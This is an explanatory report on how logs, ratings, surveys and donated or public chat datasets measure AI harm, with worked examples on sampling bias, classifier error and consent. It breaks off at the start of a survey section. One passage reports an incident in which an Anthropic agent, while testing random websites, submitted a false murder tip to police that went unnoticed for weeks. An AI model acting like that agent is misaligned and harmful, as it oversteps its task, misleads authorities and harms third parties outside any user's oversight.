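# User feedback and behavioural logs as evidence of societal harm from AI: sampling, consent and the limits of self-reports

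## Sources of evidence about harm and what each records

Developers and outsiders use several kinds of evidence to estimate how often AI systems harm people, how badly, and which people. A company that runs a chatbot stores much of what users type and what the system replies. It also collects ratings and complaints, and sometimes surveys its customers. Researchers, journalists and public bodies gather their own evidence. Accurate estimates are difficult because companies keep most of their records to run and improve a product, and each record has gaps that depend on who made it and when.

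An invented case illustrates the gaps. Dana has been quarrelling with her brother over the care of their father. She asks a chatbot to write him a message, asks for a firmer version, copies it into her phone's messaging app and sends it. Her brother, who has never used the chatbot, stops speaking to her. Three weeks later, she wishes she had written the message herself or sent nothing.

### One message in five records

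A *behavioural log* is the stored record of what users and an AI system did. The company's servers produce it while Dana types, and it contains her request, both drafts, the times and the version of the model. It does not record her sending the message, which she did in another app, or anything her brother did afterwards. An analyst also has to guess partly at her purpose. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties organisation, gives the example of a request for an email about an unpaid payment. The chat log would look the same whether the user was a fraudster or someone dreading an awkward talk with an associate. If Dana later tells the chatbot that she regrets the message, the log will record that too, but probably in a separate conversation that an analyst may be unable to connect with the draft.

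*Rating data* are the scores, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, that users choose to give inside the product. Dana would give hers within seconds of reading the draft, while she is still angry and the draft is exactly what she wanted. Her thumbs-up would be sincere, but it would contain no information about her later regret. *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (Balayn, Rao and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence into behavioural (what people do) and self-reported (what people say), and counts ratings of a model's output as self-reported. That seems right, because a rating is the user's opinion even if the company stores it beside the log.

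Complaints and incident reports come later, from someone who has concluded that an AI system did harm. To make one, Dana would have to blame the chatbot at least as much as herself, and her brother would have to know that a chatbot wrote the message. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes standing channels through which people who interact with a given system could report harm, and evaluators could pool the reports. Dana's brother would still be excluded because he did not interact with the chatbot. Public incident databases cover a wider range of victims, but *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which collected 9,001 incidents from three of them, notes that they depend on media coverage, and no newspaper will cover Dana's quarrel. Companies rarely volunteer such events either. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger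 and colleagues could match to filings with the US securities regulator, the companies themselves had reported 33.

In a survey or interview, people answer a researcher's questions on a date the researcher chooses. Their answers, like complaints, are *self-reports*, meaning what people say about their own use or harm. Months after the event, Dana can describe her brother's silence and her own regret, which no server stored. She will have forgotten the wording, may get the date wrong, and can report only harm that she has noticed and connects with the chatbot. Unlike the other sources here, a survey can reach the brother, provided the researcher samples the general population and not a company's customer list.

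The fifth source is the *donated log*, which users export themselves and give to researchers with informed consent. It has the same content as the company's log, except for anything Dana deleted first, but it comes from a known person who can answer questions about what happened next. Nicholas warns that people with the interest and technical skill to export their data may not resemble other users.

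*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides post-release evidence differently, into data on how developers integrate models, data on how people use applications, and data on impacts and incidents. The division between use and impact matters most for Dana's case, because her harm is an impact and logs record use, so anyone looking for the harm in a log has to infer it from traces. The paper also describes the collection of application-level data as inconsistent and rarely standardised, so two companies' figures may differ because they collected the data differently.

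### Users, third parties and society

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) distinguishes AI harms to individuals, groups and society, and argues that societal harm cannot be reduced to the other two. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2023) gives examples of each. A biased facial recognition system can lead to one person's wrongful prosecution, and it can wrong many people who share a skin colour. AI can also erode the rule of law, which harms even people whom no system has ever misidentified.

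For evidence from logs and feedback, it matters more whether the person harmed used the system. Dana did, but her brother is a *third party*, hurt through her use of it. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes this kind of harm as arising when an AI system changes how its users treat other people. *Diffuse harm to society* either has no particular victim whom an investigator could contact or has so many victims that each one's share is small. For example, if chatbots came to write most of people's difficult personal messages, people might trust all such messages less, including those the senders wrote themselves. Lost jobs and distorted public debate are also diffuse harms.

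Logs and user feedback cover Dana best because she has an account. The company holds her conversations, shows her the rating button and knows where to send a survey. It has none of this for her brother, and can at most read what she writes about him. Even a perfect log would not fully capture diffuse harm. Suppose a translator loses her clients to a chatbot. The clients' conversations contain competent translations and, very likely, satisfied ratings. Her loss shows up in employment figures, but only after someone has estimated what those figures would have been without AI.

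A study confined to users can miss a large part of the harm from AI. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. Malicious use, much of it deepfakes, was the most common cause. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI found that the great majority harmed the person using the system; Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed records in the AI Incident Database and found that 39% of incidents harmed members of the public going about ordinary civic life, 35% harmed users and 34% harmed vulnerable people, with overlaps. These figures are shares of the incidents that reached the press, not of all harm.

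Incident databases capture diffuse harm little better than logs do. The two databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so they exclude harm that builds up over months, such as a decline in critical thinking. Company disclosures are also less likely to cover harm to society than harm to individuals or organisations. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether firms' filings named the relevant type of risk before or after each incident. They found no mention at either time for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. Regulation does little to correct this. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside EU rules.

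AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software and websites themselves, widen the gap between users and everyone else. Dana's chatbot gave her a draft, and she decided to send it. An agent with access to her messages could have sent it without showing her. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police in July 2026. The model had been running a test on randomly selected websites, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), so no customer was watching who could have pressed a thumbs-down. The police did not know about the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the notification email went to spam, and Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September,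 ten weeks after the model submitted it.

An agent's log includes something a chat log doesn't, the tool calls, which are commands the model issues to other software. Anthropic's log contained the actual submission, while Dana's contains only a draft. But someone has to read the log to find such evidence, and the log doesn't record what happens at the recipient's end, in a police office or a stranger's inbox.

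### Potential and actualised harm

A conversation shows *potential harm* if it could lead to harm, and *actualised harm* if it contains signs that harm followed. Dana's evening with the chatbot shows potential harm because the system wrote a message with real consequences for her family and she used it unchanged. If she had come back and written that she should never have sent it, the conversation would show actualised harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found actual cases of this kind, in which users sent AI-drafted messages and then wrote things like "it wasn't me".

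A count of actualised harm tends to be too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. A count of potential harm includes people who were not harmed, such as Dana's neighbour, who sent a drafted message and was glad of it. It also omits harm that grew out of conversations nobody would have thought risky. Mixing the two kinds in one study causes problems. Li and colleagues coded the worst case when an incident report did not establish whether harm had occurred. In one report, a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, and they treated the decision as mistaken and the owner as seriously harmed. This is a defensible way to map what can go wrong, but it means that their totals include unconfirmed harm.

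### Messages, conversations, users and populations

*Prevalence* is the share of conversations, users or people affected by a harm over a stated period. The same events can produce figures that differ severalfold depending on the unit chosen.

In a hypothetical town of 4,000 adults, 1,000 use a chatbot in a given week. They hold 5,000 conversations containing 50,000 messages. Four users send other people drafts from these conversations and come to regret it. The drafts come from ten conversations, seven by one user and one by each of the other three, and 30 messages in those conversations bear on the harm. The drafts hurt six recipients, none of whom uses the chatbot.

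| Unit | Affected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 30 | 50,000 | 0.06% |
| Conversations | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Users | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| Population, users' harm only | 4 | 4,000 | 0.1% |
| Population, recipients included | 10 | 4,000 | 0.25% |

A company that wanted to report a low figure could truthfully publish 0.06%, and a critic could respond with 0.4%. Only the bottom row can include the recipients.

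The rate per user also depends on the period measured. If 1,300 people use the chatbot at least once over four such weeks and four different users are harmed each week, the monthly rate per user is 16 in 1,300, or 1.2%. If the same four are harmed every week, the rate is 0.3%. The rate per message is 0.06% in both cases, so it does not show whether a harm is spreading or recurring among the same people. Raw counts also mislead, because they rise whenever use rises. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore estimates exposure and harm separately, so that a more widely used system is not mistaken for a more harmful one.

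Published figures show the same spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. For suicide they were 0.05% and 0.15%, but the ratio between these two is meaningless because their definitions differ. The user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI acknowledges in a later post that signs of risk can be scattered over many messages and become clear only over time. A message-by-message count can therefore find nothing in a conversation that would alarm anyone who read it all.

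### Selection bias and classifier error

*Selection bias* is error that arises because the people who enter the data differ from those who do not. Suppose 40 of 1,000 users regret a drafted message, a true rate of 4%, and the company emails all 1,000 a questionnaire. If 10 of the 40 regretful users reply because they have something to report, and 48 of the other 960 reply, 17% of respondents report regret. The survey could just as easily underestimate regret. If most of the regretful users have quit and only one replies, it finds 2%. A larger mailing with the same pattern of replies would repeat either error with greater apparent precision. Some groups, such as the people who received the messages, never enter the data, and a careless reader takes their absence to mean that they were not harmed. *A pragmatic classification framework* lists this mistake among the faults it aims to correct.

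Labelling introduces a different error. Logs are too large for people to read, so analysts use a *classifier*, a model that labels each conversation, for example by type or severity of harm. Its *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. For rare harms, precision can be very low even when sensitivity and specificity are very high.

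If a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 100,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, it flags 90 harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones (1% of 99,900). Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%, and an analyst who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would put it at 1.1% when the truth is 0.1%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. False alarms on this scale could more than offset the regrets that users never report, so counts of actualised harm do not necessarily run low.

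### Why tests before release do not replace this evidence

Developers test models before release with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests take place before harm occurs and can focus on situations too rare to study easily in real traffic, which is why OpenAI runs them alongside its measurements of actual use. They cannot show how common a harm is in actual use, because the testers choose the cases. For example, OpenAI scored a new model as 92% compliant on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. The other 8% is a failure rate on conversations selected to be hard, and the company warns that such error rates do not represent average traffic.

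Another limit of benchmarks, according to Balayn and colleagues, is that a good score on a task does not mean people will use the model for that task. If people use it differently, the score is a poor guide to the resulting harms. Yet company reporting focuses more on potential than actual use. In 111 documents from six AI providers, Balayn and colleagues found that information about how people interact with the systems covered potential use in 80% of documents, on average, and actual use in 39%.

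In Dana's case, a tester could have checked beforehand whether the chatbot would write a harsh message on request or suggest waiting until morning. But whether the message did damage depended on her brother and on years of family history, which a tester had no access to.

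## Choosing which users and conversations to sample

A researcher who wants to know how often conversations like Dana's end badly first has to decide whose conversations to look at. The *target population* is the set of people or conversations that a finding should describe, such as everyone who used a chatbot in a given month. The *sampling frame* is the set from which the researcher can draw a sample. If Dana deleted her conversation, or held it without logging in, she belongs to the target population but may not be in the company's sampling frame.

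Gaps in the sampling frame matter little for many questions about chatbots, but they matter more for harm, because users and conversations are often missing for reasons connected with harm. For example, users delete conversations they are ashamed of, or the company bans them for what they did to someone else.

### Who is missing from OpenAI's figures

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. By July 2025, near the end of the study period, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The sampling frame excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, users who gave their age as under 18, people who had not logged in, deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and everyone on a business, enterprise or education plan. Some of these exclusions follow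 from what users agreed to, and all of them are reasonable in a study of what people use ChatGPT for, but in a study of harm each could hide relevant evidence.

Some people opt out of training because they write about private matters such as an illness, a lawsuit or a client's affairs. Harm from bad medical or legal advice may therefore be more common among them, or less common if people who are careful with their data are also careful with advice. Researchers cannot tell which from the data of users who did not opt out.

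Excluding under-18s hides harms that particularly concern minors, including sexual content, emotional dependence and lost learning at school. The exclusion relies on self-reported age, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 stays in the sample as an adult. Chatterji and colleagues found that adults under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults, which suggests that teenagers just below the cut-off also use ChatGPT heavily.

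Logged-out users were a minority, and the study excluded them because their messages were available only from March 2025. Some presumably just wanted a quick answer. Others may share a device with a controlling partner or parent and prefer to leave no history, and their conversations could be among the most serious.

Deletion is probably the worst of the six for counting actualised harm, because the harm itself can lead a user to delete the conversation. If Dana came back to write that she should never have sent the message, and then deleted the conversation, the clearest evidence would be gone. Deletion can also distort trends. If a company filters out deleted conversations on the day of the analysis, users have had more time to delete the older ones, so harm may seem to rise when it has not.

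Banned accounts matter most as evidence of harm to third parties. Malicious use was the most common cause of the public incidents that Li and colleagues classified, and companies also ban people for it. A sampling frame that excludes banned accounts therefore omits many fraudsters and harassers, along with the traces of their victims. Deactivated accounts may include those of people who quit because the chatbot had hurt them, or whose families closed the account after a death.

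People use chatbots for work more on business plans than on consumer plans. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 82% to 89% of conversations with Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat were for work, compared with 27% of ChatGPT messages in the consumer study. Workplace use often puts people other than the user at risk, such as job applicants whom a manager rejects on the basis of a chatbot's summary and customers who receive a wrong answer. The Copilot study covers only part of this use, because it excludes educational institutions and data that Microsoft has to keep within the EU.

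The effect of an exclusion on a published rate depends on the excluded share of the population, *q*, and the ratio of the excluded group's rate to everyone else's, *k*. The published rate equals the true rate divided by 1 + *q*(*k* − 1). Suppose the sampling frame omits 20% of conversations and harm is three times as common among them. If the included conversations have a rate of 1%, the true rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%, so the published rate is 29% too low. If the frame instead omitted banned accounts that produced only 2% of conversations but had 50 times the rate of harm, the published rate would be about half the true one. If it omitted 20% of conversations and none of them involved harm, the published rate would be 25% too high.

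OpenAI now releases similar figures regularly under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages up to September 2026 from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. It still excludes business use and also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it contains little evidence about what agents do. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) refers readers to a data dictionary for other details of the method. An earlier edition of that page (OpenAI, for data up to December 2025) lists training opt-outs, under-18s, deleted conversations and banned or deactivated accounts as exclusions. It does not mention logged-out users, but it limits the data to accounts with a declared age of at least 18, which implies that logged-out use is excluded too.

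OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which uses data from June 2026, still applied the age limit. All six exclusions are therefore probably still in place, although the October page confirms only the one for business accounts.

### Filters by topic

After setting the frame, researchers often keep only the conversations on certain topics. An economist interested in jobs, for example, may keep only those that involve work. In June 2025, that filter would have removed 73% of ChatGPT messages, or about 1.9 billion of the 2.6 billion users sent each day. It would have removed Dana's request, along with nearly everything people wrote about their relationships, health or loneliness.

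Filtering a sample also increases the share of whatever the filter keeps. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, while an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude put the figure at 33% of work-related conversations. They attribute the difference partly to the two products having different users, and note that the Claude study counted only requests that might involve an occupational task. Even if every programming message on ChatGPT were for work, programming would make up only about 16% of its work messages, so the filter could account for some of the gap but not most of it.

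Outsiders usually can't run this kind of check, because companies publish summaries and keep the conversations private. Researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions are trying to get around this with a public platform, the AI Observatory. According to Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, it pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing research datasets collected with users' consent. About 5,000 people held these conversations with 52 models between 2023 and 2025. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, says "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports.

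Because the project has the conversations themselves, it can compare results with and without a filter. If the conversations had the same mix of work and non-work use as ChatGPT's traffic, a work-only filter would leave about 6,600 of the 24,521. But pooling the seven original studies also combines their biases, in proportions that depend on how much data each study collected.

### Donated histories from four countries

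Donated logs are another way to check company figures. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study with the same main title as OpenAI's, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants found the study through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. They exported their full ChatGPT histories, ran a script that removed names and contact details, and reported their age and gender. Donation can reach people outside OpenAI's sampling frame, such as those who opted out of training, but it misses conversations they had already deleted.

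Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled the conversations with the companies' published categories to compare the results. Work made up about 21% of conversations overall and 18.5% in India, below OpenAI's global 27%. They consider the Indian figure consistent with a younger sample with more students. The comparison is loose because OpenAI classified individual messages as work or not, while the donation study sorted whole conversations into work, coursework and personal use.

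Expressive use seems to differ more, but the difference may come entirely from classification errors. OpenAI classified 11% of messages as "expressing", meaning that the user shares views or feelings without asking for information or a task. Among the donors, such conversations had grown to a fifth or more of the total in every country by early 2026. However, a human reader agreed with only 35% of the classifier's "expressive" labels, and the classifier found 78% of the conversations that the reader considered expressive. Correcting a share of 20% for both errors reduces it to about 9%.

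Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's stronger finding is that the companies' categories conceal common uses. When they used an algorithm to group the conversations by content, without fixed categories, the largest group was health and wellness in India (8.0%) and Brazil (9.2%), and translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan (7.2%). Ways of earning money online were among the top five groups in India and Pakistan. OpenAI's broad category of "practical guidance" could cover questions about symptoms, a religious practice or a doubtful scheme for making money, which carry very different risks. A researcher who relied only on OpenAI's categories to choose a sample would not know that these uses were common enough to examine.

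These percentages are not representative of any country's population. Two thirds of the donors were men, all did paid work online, and all were willing to sell their chat history. People with something painful in that history had a reason to decline. Donation does seem to yield longer exchanges. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories from 300 ChatGPT users, and their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other datasets. Donated histories are therefore useful for studying harm that builds up gradually, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is.

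### Public collections of conversations

Researchers without access to a company's logs or the money to recruit donors usually turn to public collections of conversations. The best known is WildChat. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built it by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and keeping the conversations with users' consent (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). The site's visitors are probably more technically skilled than the average user. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from 2023, has a stronger bias. Its users came to test and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that their sessions tended to open with adversarial and explicit prompts.

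Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations for *SHARECHAT* by searching web archives for links that users of five chatbots had made public. They argue that this gives a truer picture than WildChat, because people who know in advance that researchers will read their messages may behave better than usual, while ShareChat's users decided to publish only after their conversations.

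The argument is sound, but the paper's own numbers suggest that another effect is larger. If being watched made people behave better, WildChat should contain less toxic language than ShareChat. The same moderation tool instead flags about twice as much in WildChat (6.05% of user messages against 2.9%). The most likely explanation is that people do not publish conversations that embarrass them, and that a free chatbot on a third-party site attracts some users who want to write things they would not write under their own account. For a study of harm, ShareChat's selection is the more worrying of the two, because people are unlikely to share conversations that led to harm.

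The choice of dataset changes other results too. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) found that when users replied to a claim they could check, they questioned or disputed the chatbot's answer 30.3% of the time in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. The two datasets also differ in their models and conversation length, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from how the data were gathered.

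Cleaning removes still more conversations. The standard release of the newest WildChat has 3.2 million. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the original, had been removed. Estimates of the prevalence of abuse based on that release will therefore be far too low. Outside researchers add their own filters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded conversations labelled adversarial or explicit before sampling 100,000 from an earlier WildChat release. That makes sense for a study of ordinary failures, but the resulting rates do not apply to WildChat as a whole.

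WildChat's peculiarities also affect the companies' studies. OpenAI tested the classifiers behind Signals on WildChat conversations, and Counts and colleagues derived part of their list of user intents from it. A company's classifier may therefore have had little testing on uses that are rare in WildChat.

### How many conversations a study needs

A random sample from a good sampling frame can contain no harmful conversations even when harm occurs. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would produce a sample with no cases at least 5% of the time is about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no cases in 10,000 conversations is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 harmful conversations a day at a company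 that handles 100 million conversations daily.

The rule assumes that the researcher would recognise every case. If the classifier misses half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Estimating a rate takes far more data than setting an upper bound on it. For a rare harm, the 95% margin of error as a fraction of the rate is about 1.96/√*c*, where *c* is the number of cases found. A margin of 10% of the rate requires (1.96/0.1)², or about 384 cases. If the harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a study needs about 3.8 million conversations to find that many.

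Few published samples are that large. OpenAI's original study covered 1.1 million conversations, in which a researcher would expect 110 cases and a margin of about 19%. The first edition of Signals used 100,000 messages a month, according to OpenAI, so a harm present in one message in 10,000 would turn up about ten times. With ten cases, the true rate could be anywhere from half to nearly twice the estimate, and an apparent jump from one month to the next would be weak evidence of a real change. A pool the size of the AI Observatory's, 24,521 conversations, would contain two or three cases on average, and about one such pool in twelve would contain none.

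These calculations also require each conversation to be independent of the others, which is not the case when many come from the same person. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance about an illness will probably do it again, and the second conversation adds less information than a stranger's would. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and ρ measures how alike one user's conversations are, from 0 to 1. Donors in the four-country study contributed an average of 162 conversations each. With a modest ρ of 0.05, the divisor is about 9, and their 202,590 conversations carry as much information as about 22,000 independent ones. The real loss would be greater because some donors contributed far more than others.

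Roy Chowdhury and Garimella accounted for this by repeatedly drawing users at random from their own data, keeping all of each user's conversations together, and recording how much the results varied over 5,000 draws. By this test, 21 differences between demographic groups looked real, but only four remained after correcting for the number of comparisons. A study that treated the conversations as independent would probably have reported many more.

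### Heavy users and the unit of sampling

A handful of people can determine a conversation-level rate. Imagine 1,000 users, of whom 990 hold five conversations a week each and ten hold 495 each. The ten account for half of the 9,900 conversations. Suppose 99 of each heavy user's conversations show signs of emotional dependence, as do ten conversations among everyone else, each from a different person. The figures for the same week are then:

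- 1,000 of 9,900 conversations, or 10.1%
- 20 of 1,000 users with at least one such conversation, or 2%
- 0.4%, if the researcher works out each user's own share of such conversations and averages the shares

The first figure describes the chatbot's workload, so it would suit a company deciding how much of its traffic needs a safeguard. The second shows how many people are affected. The third estimates the chance that a randomly chosen conversation from a randomly chosen user shows the problem. Taking the first figure to mean that a tenth of users are dependent on a chatbot would be wrong by a factor of five.

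The conversation-level figure is also unstable in small studies. A researcher who samples 100 of these 1,000 users and reads everything they wrote has about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten heavy users. The estimate would then be near 0.2%, but including just one heavy user would raise it to about 10%.

For part of their study, covering about 130,000 users, Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples. One weighted people by how much they wrote. The other took at most six messages from each person, which stops heavy users from dominating but makes it hard to detect harm that appears in only a few of a person's messages. If 1% of someone's messages show signs of a crisis, six random messages have only about a 6% chance of including one.

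Sampling messages instead of conversations also changes how common a behaviour appears. OpenAI's original study picked conversations at random and then one message from each, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. Signals picks messages at random, which gives a conversation of 100 messages a hundred times the weight of a conversation with only one. Since emotional dependence tends to produce long conversations, it would probably look more common in Signals even if nobody's behaviour had changed. OpenAI says the switch caused some variation in the shares it reports.

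Automated use can distort the count in the same way. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* started with about a million English conversations from the newer WildChat release and kept 247,830 after removing those with frequently repeated wording. Repetition on that scale looks more like the work of scripts than of people. Including the removed conversations in a harm rate would make the denominator about four times as large, even though there may have been no person in them who could be harmed.

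### Stratified sampling and reweighting

When harm is rare and concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, reviewers of a simple random sample spend most of their time on harmless conversations. *Stratified sampling* divides the frame into groups, called strata, and draws a set number from each. Counts and colleagues used it to compare industries, sampling about 17,500 conversations each from banking, manufacturing and consulting, regardless of how much each industry used Copilot. Equal samples make the comparison equally precise for all three industries, but the combined 52,000 conversations do not represent Copilot's users as a whole.

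To study harm, the researcher would *oversample* the risky stratum, taking a larger share of it than of the rest, and then correct for this with weights, so that each sampled conversation counts for the number of conversations it represents. In the following invented example, a company has a million conversations, 20,000 of them about health or emotional distress.

| Stratum | Conversations | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Weight | Estimated harmful |
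|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health or distress | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 101 | | 249 |

The weighted estimate is 249 in a million, or about 0.025%. An analyst who forgot the weights would report 101 in 30,000, more than 13 times too high. A simple random sample of 30,000 would have contained only seven or eight harmful conversations, too few to identify what the harms had in common. The stratified sample contains 100 in the risky stratum alone, and it reduces the uncertainty of the overall estimate by about two fifths.

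Its weak point is the single case in the second row. If one case is expected, chance alone would produce none more than a third of the time, giving a total of 200, and two about a fifth of the time, giving 298. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the conversations that looked safe, which is a reason not to put the whole budget into the risky stratum, especially as the sorting is never perfect. For example, Dana asked for help with a message, and a classifier could easily have filed her request under writing.

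Weights can also adjust a sample that is unbalanced by accident. Men made up 77% of the Indian donors in the four-country study. If a harm affected 2% of women and 1% of men, the raw rate would be about 1.2%, while weighting the sexes equally would give 1.5%. The researcher must know the make-up of the target population to choose the right weights, but the share of women among India's ChatGPT users is itself an estimate. Weighting by gender also assumes that the women who donated resemble those who did not.

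Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the sample. The first edition of Signals weighted its messages so that each day counted in proportion to its actual traffic, a minor correction that multiplied each message by at most 1.5. Larger weights would not have provided information about under-18s, because the data included none. For such a group, a researcher can publish a range by putting several plausible values of *k* into the exclusion formula, or collect separate data, for instance by surveying teenagers.

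## Obtaining consent to use conversations and feedback

Whether a researcher may use a user's conversation, and how long it is kept, depends on what the user agreed to. She accepted terms of service when she opened her account, and she probably left on a setting that lets the company train models on her chats. If she pressed thumbs-up, she gave a further permission, perhaps without knowing it. An outside researcher would normally ask her to sign a consent form approved by an ethics committee, and only that form would tell her about a particular study.

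### Terms of service and training settings

Terms of service give a company broad permission to use conversations but give users little information about that use. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compares two versions of Anthropic's privacy policy. In the older version, Anthropic listed "research" among its uses of personal data. In the version in force since 8 July 2026, it specifies research on "the societal impacts of AI" and adds that it may publish aggregated findings. A user who reads the newer version learns that Anthropic may study harm in her conversations, but not when, how or whether it already has. Her main way to withdraw is to delete the conversations.

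Training settings offer more control, but the default favours the company. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* (Christakis) compared five chatbots and found that all of them train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic was the last to switch. Until 2025 it trained on chats only if users turned the setting on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). The pop-up announcing the change had a large "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "on" (Field, *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*).

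An opt-out from training is also narrower than it sounds. OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also stops training on old chats, but cannot remove them from models it has already trained. Neither company promises that opting out of training keeps a conversation out of research. Anthropic lists training and research as separate purposes, and its setting covers only training. OpenAI excluded opted-out users from its study of ChatGPT, although its description of the setting did not require this.

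Turning off "Keep activity" in Google's Gemini stops training on future chats, but it also stops Gemini from saving them, so a user who wants to return to a conversation has a reason to leave the setting on. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), even when the setting is off, Google may still use chats for safety purposes, with help from human reviewers, and no Gemini setting controls its use of chats to create anonymised data.

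### Ratings as permission

Clicking a rating button can override a user's choices about how their data is used. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic makes the same exception for material that users report through its feedback tools. If a user submits feedback while "Keep activity" is off, Google also collects their chats from the previous 24 hours, including uploaded files and data from connected apps.

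Suppose Dana used Gemini with activity off. In the morning she asked about her father's dementia medicine, and in the evening she rated a message it had drafted to her brother. Google would otherwise have kept both chats for 72 hours, but her rating could send both to reviewers and extend their storage to three years.

Christakis found that at least two of the five chatbots let a rating override the opt-out without warning the user. A warning is feasible, since in OpenAI's testing tool for developers the thumbs-down button appears only if the customer's organisation has enabled feedback sharing, and the form mentions training. Anthropic used to class feedback as "affirmative consent" and keep it for ten years, according to an old copy of its *How long do you store personal data*. But someone who presses thumbs-down has agreed to tell the company that an answer was bad, which is much less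 than agreeing to years of storage.

The table compares Google's storage periods with those in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Situation | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| User allows training | Up to 5 years in training systems, de-identified | 18 months by default |
| User refuses training | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| User sends feedback | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
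| Safety system flags the chat | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 | No fixed period |
| Human reviewer reads the chat | No separate period | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it |

Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account. This protects the user from a curious reviewer, but it also means that nobody can find the chats to delete them if the user later changes their mind.

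### Informed consent under ethics review

In a university study, an ethics committee normally checks the plan before the researchers approach anyone. US rules for federally funded research require researchers to explain the study's purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and confidentiality protections, and to tell participants that they can stop at any time without penalty. The approved plan sets how long researchers can keep the data. If a participant withdraws, researchers can delete that participant's log, but they cannot recall a published dataset that others have copied.

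Companies that pay for their own research generally don't have to follow these rules, although some borrow parts of them. For example, Anthropic tells participants in its AI-run interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, and that it may share their responses with outside researchers, depending on choices they make during the session. This notice is far more specific than a privacy policy, but it does not mention an ethics committee.

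### A survey of what users find acceptable

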